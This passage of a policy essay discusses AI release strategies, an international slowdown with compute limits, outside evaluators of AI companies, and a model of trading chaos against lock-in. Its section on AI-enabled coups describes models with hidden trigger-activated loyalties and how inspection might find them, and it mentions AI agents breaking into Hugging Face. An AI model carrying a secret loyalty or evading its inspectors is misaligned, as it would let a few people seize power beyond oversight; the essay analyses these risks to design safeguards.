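The strategy also depends on good defences being possible and on people paying for them. If a cheap weapon had no adequate defence, d/acc would offer little protection, and Bostrom's hard case would remain. Air filters and secure software would also do little against an AI far more capable than people. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that his strategy might be too slow if such an AI arrived soon. As a last resort, he considered an emergency power to cut the world's AI computing by 90% or more for a year or two. Such a power would need central control over hardware, which shows how hard it is to meet both of his conditions in an emergency.

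### Staged release, early access and vetting

Developers have several options between full secrecy and open weights. One is a staged release, in which a company starts with a few users and adds more as it learns what can go wrong. OpenAI's cyber programme grew this way. It began in February 2026 and by April was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. The company can stop at any stage, which is a great advantage over publishing the weights. But it decides when to move to the next stage, and it may find reasons to keep a profitable product exclusive.

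Early access for defenders has a clearer end. Maintainers of important software might get a model three months before the public, use it to fix what they can, and then lose their exclusive access. This would limit both lock-in and chaos fairly well if they could work fast enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes tools, announced in November, that find flaws and draft patches, though engineers still review each patch before using it. A small team of volunteers with hundreds of patches to review could easily need more than three months. Money would help, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services, although OpenAI would again be the distributor.

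A developer could also give defenders access to the model for a fixed period, say six months, before publishing the weights. This would keep many centres of power only slightly behind the leaders. It would be a poor choice for a model that could help make a plague, because the developer could not recall the weights if publishing them proved to be a mistake.

Permanent vetting lets a developer offer dangerous functions for years without publishing them, but it becomes less reliable as it expands. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing the account to a thief, a programme with 50 users has about a 5% chance of at least one such case in a year. With 5,000 users, the chance is over 99%. This may be acceptable in cybersecurity, because the developer can close the account, victims can usually recover, and a wider programme protects far more computers. An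 outside body that heard appeals from rejected applicants would make the developer's power over access less arbitrary. But if one misuse could start a pandemic, the programme would have to stay very small, however fair its rules were.

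## An international slowdown of AI and outside inspection of its developers

Vetting a model's users does not slow the companies training its successor. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of those companies asked for the means to slow this work down, and in October Anthropic began letting outsiders watch some of it. A slowdown would give people time to make AI safer and to prepare for its misuse. But anyone able to stop other people's AI work might continue their own, so a slowdown could also help somebody gain lasting control. Outside inspection might guard against both dangers, depending on what the inspectors look for and who sends them.

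### What a slowdown needs

A slowdown needs a limit on what developers may do, a way to detect breaches, someone to enforce the limit, and a rule for lifting it.

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because training a leading model takes so much of it. Suppose countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs at 40% of that speed, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations in 100 days, so a developer would need about 290,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would use about 400 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. With 5,000 chips, the same training run would take about 16 years.

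Enforcement is harder than inspection. If inspectors found an illegal site, other countries could refuse to sell its owner more chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the site or bomb it. Refusing to sell chips does little against a country that already has enough of them, and bombing a great power's data centre could start a war. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946 partly because the Soviet Union would not accept punishments it could not veto, and China or the United States might well reject similar terms for AI.

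*Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme for AI developers, compares four ways of making them stop when a model turns out to be dangerous: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests several companies' models, and a law that requires both tests and pauses. In the auditor's version, every company pauses if any one model fails. This removes the incentive to overtake a rival that has stopped, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. If each of five companies had a 4% chance of wrongly failing in a given year, the whole industry would have an 18% chance of stopping needlessly.

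Under this scheme, developers resume once they meet safety thresholds. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide whether a developer has met them, and a body that never found the evidence good enough could keep the halt going forever. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A sunset clause would prevent an accidental permanent ban, but it might also end the halt while the danger remained.

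### Four possible futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and think that building AI far more capable than people any time soon would, by default, lead to human extinction.

They favour building an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI work on demand, and then using it to halt that work, possibly for decades. In the second future, the American government races to build such AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere, which goes well beyond merging the Western AGI projects. In the third, which they call "Light-Touch", governments leave companies mostly alone, much as they do now. In the last, the United States and China hold each other back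 by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The table gives their rating of each risk.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

By these ratings, a halt carries no more risk of lock-in than the present course and less of every other risk, so there is no trade-off between them. But the ratings are rough judgements based on general descriptions, and "Mid" could cover both a 4% risk and an 8% risk. Lock-in on the present course might come from a company or government that pulled far ahead, whereas under a halt it might come from whoever ran the Off Switch.

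Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends". They think careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the risk, but how to design it is one of the roughly 400 research questions they hope others will help answer. Their case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept an enforcer with uncertain safeguards, while someone who puts it at 2% might not.

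The threat of sabotage needs no central enforcer. It resembles Deudney's mutual restraint, except that the rivals restrain each other by threats instead of by agreement. Each side would need security strong enough to keep terrorists out, but weak enough for the other government to see what was happening and interfere. It is hard to imagine anyone achieving that balance deliberately. Barnett and Scher suspect that if the rivals did let each other see enough to make the threats work, the result would start to look like an Off Switch.

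They also give a reason not to leave the choice too late. As models that can help with AI research spread, more people become capable of advanced AI development, and a halt would work only if all of them stopped. An open-weight release today could therefore make a slowdown harder to arrange several years from now, even if nobody used that model to hurt anyone.

### Watching chips instead of people

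The obvious objection to an indefinite worldwide pause is that it would need something close to a world government. One large country that refused to join could undo the pause, so some authority would have to be able to overrule that country for as long as the pause lasted. A person who fears permanent tyranny might think it self-defeating to create such an authority to prevent dangerous AI.

The best reply is that monitoring AI development is far narrower than monitoring people. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them are enormous. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory, check that they reached their intended destinations, and examine what the biggest data centres were doing. They wouldn't need to monitor private conversations. As with Bostrom's controls on DNA synthesis, a tyrant who inherited the records would learn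 little about dissidents.

Countries have also inspected each other without a common government. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic loosely modeled its idea of a coordinated pause on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's territory. The treaty had no enforcer, and each side complied because the other could leave. It ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. An arrangement like that poses little danger of world tyranny, but the treaty lasted only 32 years, which may be too short for a halt that has to last until the science is ready.

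The chip argument also gets weaker with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, the number of chips required in the earlier example would drop quickly from 290,000.

| Years since the halt began | Chips needed to train the same model in 100 days |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 290,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 |
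| 8 | 44 |
| 10 | 5 |

Two years into a halt, inspectors would still be looking for a large industrial site, but after ten years they would be looking for equipment that could fit in a cupboard. By then a halt could work only if governments watched researchers, restricted what they published or searched private buildings, so policing chips would largely mean policing people.

A halt would probably slow this research, since people need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips required fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, a developer would still need about 21,000 after ten years. But to slow the research this much, a halt would have to cover many smaller experiments, and Barnett and Scher list the protection of "algorithmic secrets" as a research topic because chip controls may not be enough. So the reply to the world-government objection works well for a pause of a year or two but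 rather badly for one of several decades.

Even a narrow system would give its operators some power. If most of the economy ran on AI, a body that could switch off data centres could threaten a country or a company much as an electricity supplier could. Requiring several countries to agree before any shutdown would be safer, but if one of them had broken the rules, it could block action against itself.

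### The two calls for pacing

The proposals that got the most attention in 2026 call for much less than a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed at one count by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that automated AI research could move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

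The statement doesn't set a limit or name anyone to enforce one. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later but did not want a pause. The signatories also disagree about the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, who hopes the tools will not become sprawling or excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis, and the record of emergency powers gives that reason some support.

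In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the statement but admits that it means giving some group of people a collective way to steer part of the world's future. He grants that there are reasons to worry about that, and says people should therefore work out the best way to do it. He quotes another supporter, Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

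Two months later, Dario Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. He thinks they now can, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

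His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like their own employees have. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

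The last step may conflict with another of Amodei's aims. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions make sense if the main danger is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI. But the Chinese government would see a slowdown on these terms as accepting checks on its AI work while its rival kept a lead. Stalin had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

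AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules in the United States and extending them abroad later. Slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If this effect is large, the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for a treaty. The effect would help much less if China learned to advance without American models.

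By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also said Anthropic would stop if it decided nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice if that were true.

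### What the companies have to gain

A slowdown would cost AI companies a lot of money, which makes their support for one more believable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering and that xAI has raised $20 billion to build more. Such companies risk putting off investors when they say their product may be too dangerous to improve at full speed.

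Still, a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. If five companies agree to stop at the same level, a sixth that is still behind can never overtake them, and rules that require expensive audits hurt small companies more than large ones. Warnings about a product's power also advertise it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal for a pause mechanism was a genuine call to slow down. A better test than guessing at motives is whether a company supports limits that would bind it even when it was ahead, and whether it lets someone else decide when those limits apply.

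Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. An exemption from Congress would solve the legal problem, but antitrust law is also one of the main protections against concentrated private power. The exemption would be safer if it covered only agreements to test models and delay dangerous training, and did not let companies divide up customers or fix prices.

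Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do nothing about accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and it would widen the gap between what AI companies have and what everybody else has. For people worried about lock-in, a race that continues in private is worse than one they can see. Limits therefore have to cover what companies train and use internally, as well as what they sell.

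### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why that gap matters. Anyone who wanted to overthrow a government used to need many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Advanced AI could make these people unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

The authors describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, so that a military robot passes every security test and then joins a coup once the army has deployed it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use them to gather power until nobody could stop them.

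Secret loyalties are especially hard to find by testing. Suppose a model acts on a secret loyalty when its input contains a particular string of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁴ such strings, so a billion random tests would have about one chance in a million billion of finding the right string. Inspectors would do better to look at how the company trained the model, because people had to write the examples that taught it to respond to the string and add them to the training data.

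Many of the same inspections would catch unsafe models. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind is likely to reveal.

| What inspectors examine | Unsafe models | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finished model's answers | Often | Rarely | No |
| Training data, code and records of who changed them | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Records of how the company used its chips | Hidden training runs | Hidden training runs | Hidden models |
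| Logs of staff using AI inside the company | Agents that attack other systems | Only if someone uses the loyalty | Often |
| Private interviews with staff | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |

Inspectors who test only finished models mainly guard against chaos. If they can also see the training process, the chips and the internal logs, they can guard against both chaos and lock-in with little extra work, because the same records show whether agents are attacking a website and whether the chief executive is using a model that nobody else knows about. Amodei proposed that evaluators examine training as well as completed models, chiefly to catch careless or misaligned AI. Those evaluators would also be well placed to find a secret loyalty in a model, provided they were told to look for one.

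His proposed speed limit on self-improvement has a similar double benefit. If AI designs its own successor without human involvement, it might secretly pass on a loyalty that one person gave it years earlier. Involving several people in the design of each new generation slows a dangerous acceleration and gives more people a chance to notice tampering.

### Who the inspectors answer to

Anthropic was the first company to take Amodei's first step. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

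CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with less access work under tighter rules. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

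The voluntary White House Accord asks for less. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

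Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the parallel is imperfect.

| | METR at Anthropic | White House Accord | American bank examiners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the inspectors | Anthropic | Each company | The government |
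| What they see | Nearly everything the risk staff see, but not customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Enough to judge whether the company's controls work | Nearly all of the bank's records |
| Who hears the findings | The company and, apart from redactions, the public | A committee of the company's board | The regulator |
| What can follow a bad finding | Public criticism | The committee has to see that the company fixes the problem | Orders, fines, dismissal of managers or closure |

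In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

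These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but Gyges goes too far in dismissing it as a check. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators, everyone would know, and the decision would itself be a warning. Publishing a shocking finding can also have a large effect. A report that a chief executive had built a secret loyalty into a model would probably lead to a police investigation. Publication would do less when a finding is serious but arguable, such as a 3% risk that a profitable new model escapes control, because Anthropic could disagree with the report and carry on.

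The accord is even weaker against a coup. It calls for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", which a model would do if the chief executive had intended it to obey him secretly. An auditor chosen by the company would find this loyalty only by looking beyond the stated dangers, which include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The independent board committee might help, since its members could dismiss the chief executive, but only if they learned of the loyalty before he used it.

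By December it was clear that outside evaluators would get less access than originally promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but finds that neither gives them as much access as an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that legally requiring companies to publish risk reports would do much by itself. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps a separate one that it takes more seriously.

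A law could fix some of this without creating a powerful new agency. It could let a public body choose the inspectors from a list of qualified ones and pay them from a levy on all the companies. It could also give the inspectors the right to report urgent dangers to a court, which could order a company to suspend a training run for 30 days while both sides presented evidence. The inspectors would then have some power to act on what they found, but the court would make the final decision.

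### Who inspects the government

Inspecting AI developers as examiners inspect banks is a good approach only if the government is trustworthy, and in two of the three coup routes a government official may be trying to seize power. A president who appointed the inspectors could tell them to ignore an AI's secret loyalty to him. He could also learn from them which company had the AI best at hacking, then demand exclusive use of that AI. Government inspection could therefore reduce the danger from companies but increase the danger from the state.

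Anthropic's inspection terms already leave a gap because METR cannot see customer data. That restriction is reasonable when the customer is a hospital. But if the customer is an intelligence agency, that data would show whether the agency was using the model against the president's opponents.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies supplied an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only a third of them. Using several suppliers would not help if the president openly ordered that the drones be loyal to him. To guard against that, somebody outside the executive has to examine the systems before the army relies on them. Inspectors working for the legislature, some of them chosen by the opposition, could test whether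 the drones would obey an order to keep members out of the chamber. South Korean soldiers hesitated over such an order in 2024, and a government that replaces soldiers with drones should have to show that the drones would refuse it.

The strongest argument against outside inspection is that each additional inspector might leak military secrets. If each had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a year, the risk of a leak would be about 2.5% with five inspectors and nearly 10% with twenty. That risk is worth reducing, but inspectors can examine a model on the army's own computers without taking a copy. A leak would therefore usually reveal what the system does without letting anyone else run it, which is much less dangerous than the theft of its weights.

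An international slowdown could give inspectors a stronger motive to look for secret government projects. Chinese officials checking American data centres would be eager to find one, and so would Americans checking China's. A leader planning to use such a project against his own people would have to hide it from a foreign rival as well as from his legislature. Counting chips to stop a race would therefore also make a coup harder to prepare.

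Governments might prefer a different bargain, in which each exempts its own military projects and helps the other stop everyone else. This would be easier to negotiate than a limit on themselves and would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small companies. But it would also leave two governments with exclusive access to the strongest AI and hardly anyone able to check what they did with it. A slowdown meant to prevent lock-in has to bind the governments that enforce it. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would let each government tell the other about an accident but would not give either the right to inspect the other's projects.

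## Ranking the two risks by numbers

A government that agrees to slow AI down may have to accept a greater danger of tyranny to reduce the danger of disorder. That choice would be easier to judge if both dangers had been measured, and two works come close to doing so. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan estimated the chance of a lasting world tyranny, and in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a single scale of harm. Their figures do not settle which danger should come first, mainly because they cover different periods and define disaster differently.

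### Caplan's estimate of world tyranny

In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, but he thinks a rough number is better than none. Probabilities of 2% and 0.1% show which of two risks someone considers greater, while calling both "serious" does not.

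Caplan's reasoning starts from how totalitarian regimes ended. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions were starving. The systems softened when new leaders took over who were unwilling to continue them unchanged. Caplan thinks these leaders had lost faith largely because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with, so his estimates depend heavily on how many countries there are.

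| Condition | Caplan's probability of a lasting world tyranny |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and the overall chance of such a tyranny is 5%, then the chance of a single world state is at most 20%. Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60%, his overall figure should be at least 15%. He may have meant a looser union whose members stay formally independent, but he gives no estimate for that case.

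Caplan concludes that there may be a trade-off between preventing totalitarianism and preventing other catastrophes. People who fear plagues, terrorists or climate change may ask the world's countries to unite against them, and he warns that unification may turn out to be "the greater threat". He accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks history supports moderation. In the twentieth century, many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich, while many that waged total war on it starved.

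By Caplan's own numbers, uniting would raise the chance of a lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25%, so it would have to remove about 25 percentage points of some equally bad risk to be worthwhile. Perhaps no single danger is that large, but all the dangers of the next 1,000 years combined might be. Caplan does not estimate them in the chapter, but in a 2008 blog post on Econlib he wrote that of all the horrors in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. His warning therefore depends on judging the other risks to be small, and a reader who thinks engineered plagues or uncontrolled AI are likely has no reason to accept it.

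Bostrom raised a different objection in correspondence with Caplan, suggesting that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but he worried that it might later decay, with no free country left outside it. He also thought it highly implausible that one country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself long enough to rule the world. MacAskill takes that possibility seriously, and anyone who agrees with him should think a single world power more likely than Caplan did.

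Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic also gives a reason to think that tyranny makes other disasters more likely. Officials in a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news because it sounds disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such regimes can deal forcefully with a danger once the leader believes in it, as Stalin did when he made the atomic bomb his top priority.

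### The panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, without names, and may change their minds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

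For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about; 120 claimed expertise in "dangerous capabilities" and 80 in "power centralization".

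The category of dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as hacking, deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own aims, so it mixes chaos with loss of control. A separate category for weapons and cyberattacks covers only deliberate use by people and is closer to the danger of proliferation. Power centralization covers AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, which includes an unfair distribution of wealth as well as anything resembling lock-in.

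| | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| The same with pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who chose it as one of their three top concerns | 21.6% | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Dangerous capabilities are 3.5 points ahead of power centralization, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −4 to +11 points, so the order could easily be reversed. With mitigations, the gap shrinks to one point. When the whole panel chose top concerns from all 24 risks, power centralization led by about five people at most.

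The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right. Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. If these tendencies raised every estimate by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same, but they may not have.

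### Different periods and different disasters

Caplan's 5% and the panel's 18% are much further apart than they look, because Caplan's covers 1,000 years and the panel's covers five. If a lasting world tyranny were equally likely to arise in any year, Caplan's figure would be about 0.026% over five years, and the panel's is about 700 times that. Both could still be right, because Caplan counts only a regime that governs the whole world for at least 1,000 years, while the panel's catastrophes include a financial loss of $100 billion, which one very large monopoly might cause without governing anyone.

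Neither estimate deals well with permanence. Caplan's figure counts a tyranny of 1,000 years and one of a million years as the same event, although he says that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The panel's scale puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that it might belong closer to 100 million.

That doubt is large enough to decide the ranking. If every catastrophe from power centralization were a case of lock-in, power centralization would rank level with dangerous capabilities once lock-in counted as 1.2 times as bad as the panel's other catastrophes. If only a tenth were, lock-in would have to count as about three times as bad. The suggested correction from one million deaths to 100 million is a factor of 100, far more than either case requires. A reader who thinks lock-in could be permanent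 will apply a correction of roughly that size, but one who expects any regime to fall within a few centuries may not.

The study also leaves out what a government would most need to know. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk would be with and without mitigations, but not what the mitigations were or whether a measure against one risk would make another worse. Two experts could give the same answer while one imagined safety tests and the other a world surveillance agency.

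### A model of central control

A simple model can show what difference that missing information makes. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Let c be the degree of central control, from 0, where no authority can stop anyone from doing anything, to 1, where an authority can stop everyone. Let a be the expected loss from chaos when c = 0, and b the expected loss from lock-in when c = 1. A loss of 1 means losing everything the future could have held.

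Suppose first that each extra bit of control removes the same amount of chaos and adds the same danger of lock-in:

Expected loss = a(1 − c) + bc

In this version, the best choice depends only on which risk is larger. With a = 0.21 and b = 0.20, the best choice is complete control, but if a were 0.19, it would be no control at all. So a change of 0.02 in one estimate switches the best choice from a world police state to anarchy, and a compromise is never better than both extremes. People who insist on ranking the two risks and acting only on the larger one are implicitly using a model like this.

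The first steps of control, such as checks on DNA orders, may be much better value than the last, such as cameras in every home. Squaring both terms captures this:

Expected loss = a(1 − c)² + bc²

The loss is now smallest where a little more control would add as much risk of lock-in as it would remove risk of chaos. This happens when a(1 − c) = bc, so the best level of control is c = a/(a + b), which gives a loss of ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.2, the best level is c = 0.5 and the loss is 0.10, half the loss at either extreme. If one risk is ten times as large as the other, the best level is about 0.91 when chaos is the larger risk and 0.09 when lock-in is, so ranking gives nearly the right answer when the gap is that wide.

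Now suppose a safeguard, such as outside inspection of those in control, cuts b from 0.2 to 0.05. The best level of control rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.04.

| Situation | Control | Loss from chaos | Loss from lock-in | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Safeguard works, same control | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Safeguard works, more control | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
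| Safeguard fails, more control | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.136 |

The safeguard protects against tyranny, but it ends up reducing chaos more, because it makes stronger control safe enough to use. The last row shows that a government that believed in a useless safeguard would increase its control and leave the world worse off than if nobody had invented the safeguard. With these numbers, raising control from 0.5 to 0.8 is worthwhile only if the safeguard has at least a 62% chance of working. It would be wiser to test the safeguard while control is still at 0.5.

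Economists have applied similar reasoning to ordinary government. In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) argue that understanding capitalist institutions requires understanding a basic trade-off between the costs of disorder and dictatorship. They use it to explain which institutions are efficient and what happened when colonial powers transplanted theirs. But countries can usually replace a court system that turns out badly, so even a good account of their choices is little help with a choice that nobody could reverse.

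The curved model also assumes that partial control gives substantial protection, but partial control might be almost useless against a virus that could kill billions from one release. Suppose the loss from chaos were a(1 − c²), which falls slowly at first and quickly at the end, while the loss from lock-in rose steadily as bc. With a and b at 0.2, the total loss would be 0.25 at half control and 0.20 at either extreme, because half control would bring half the danger of lock-in but only a quarter of the protection from chaos. Whether a compromise is better than an extreme therefore depends on how much protection each increase in control provides, which neither Caplan nor the Delphi panel estimated.

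### When chaos ends in lock-in

The model treats the two losses as separate, but one disaster can cause the other. In another invented example, chaos has a probability of 0.20 and a loss of 0.1, and lock-in from causes other than chaos has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of 1. The expected losses are 0.02 from chaos and 0.04 from lock-in, so lock-in ranks first.

Suppose, however, that 30% of chaotic periods end in lock-in because frightened people accept a ruler they can never remove. The loss in those cases is 1, while in the other 70% it is still 0.1. The expected loss from chaos becomes

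0.20 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.074.

That is nearly twice the loss from lock-in that starts in other ways, so chaos becomes the first cause to address. The ranking changes when more than about 11% of chaotic periods end in lock-in.

Lock-in is still much worse than chaos in this example. Lock-in, including cases that begin as chaos, accounts for 0.10 of the total expected loss of 0.114. People could therefore use the same numbers to argue both that lock-in is the greater danger and that governments should start by preventing chaos.

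The link also affects how much a measure against chaos can raise the risk of lock-in and still be worthwhile. Without the link, halving the probability of chaos would save 0.01, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of lock-in by less than 1 percentage point. With the link, it would save 0.037, and the limit would rise to 3.7 points. This is a strong argument for firm measures against disorder if the 30% is realistic. The record of emergency powers cannot confirm that figure, because cause and effect are uncertain and none of the regimes in the record lasted long enough to count as lock-in.

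The Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell argues that describing risks only in words prevents rational comparison and does not systematically account for how risks depend on one another. The example supports her second point, because calling chaos "moderate" and lock-in "severe" would hide that preventing one might be the best way to prevent the other.

### Risk-risk analysis

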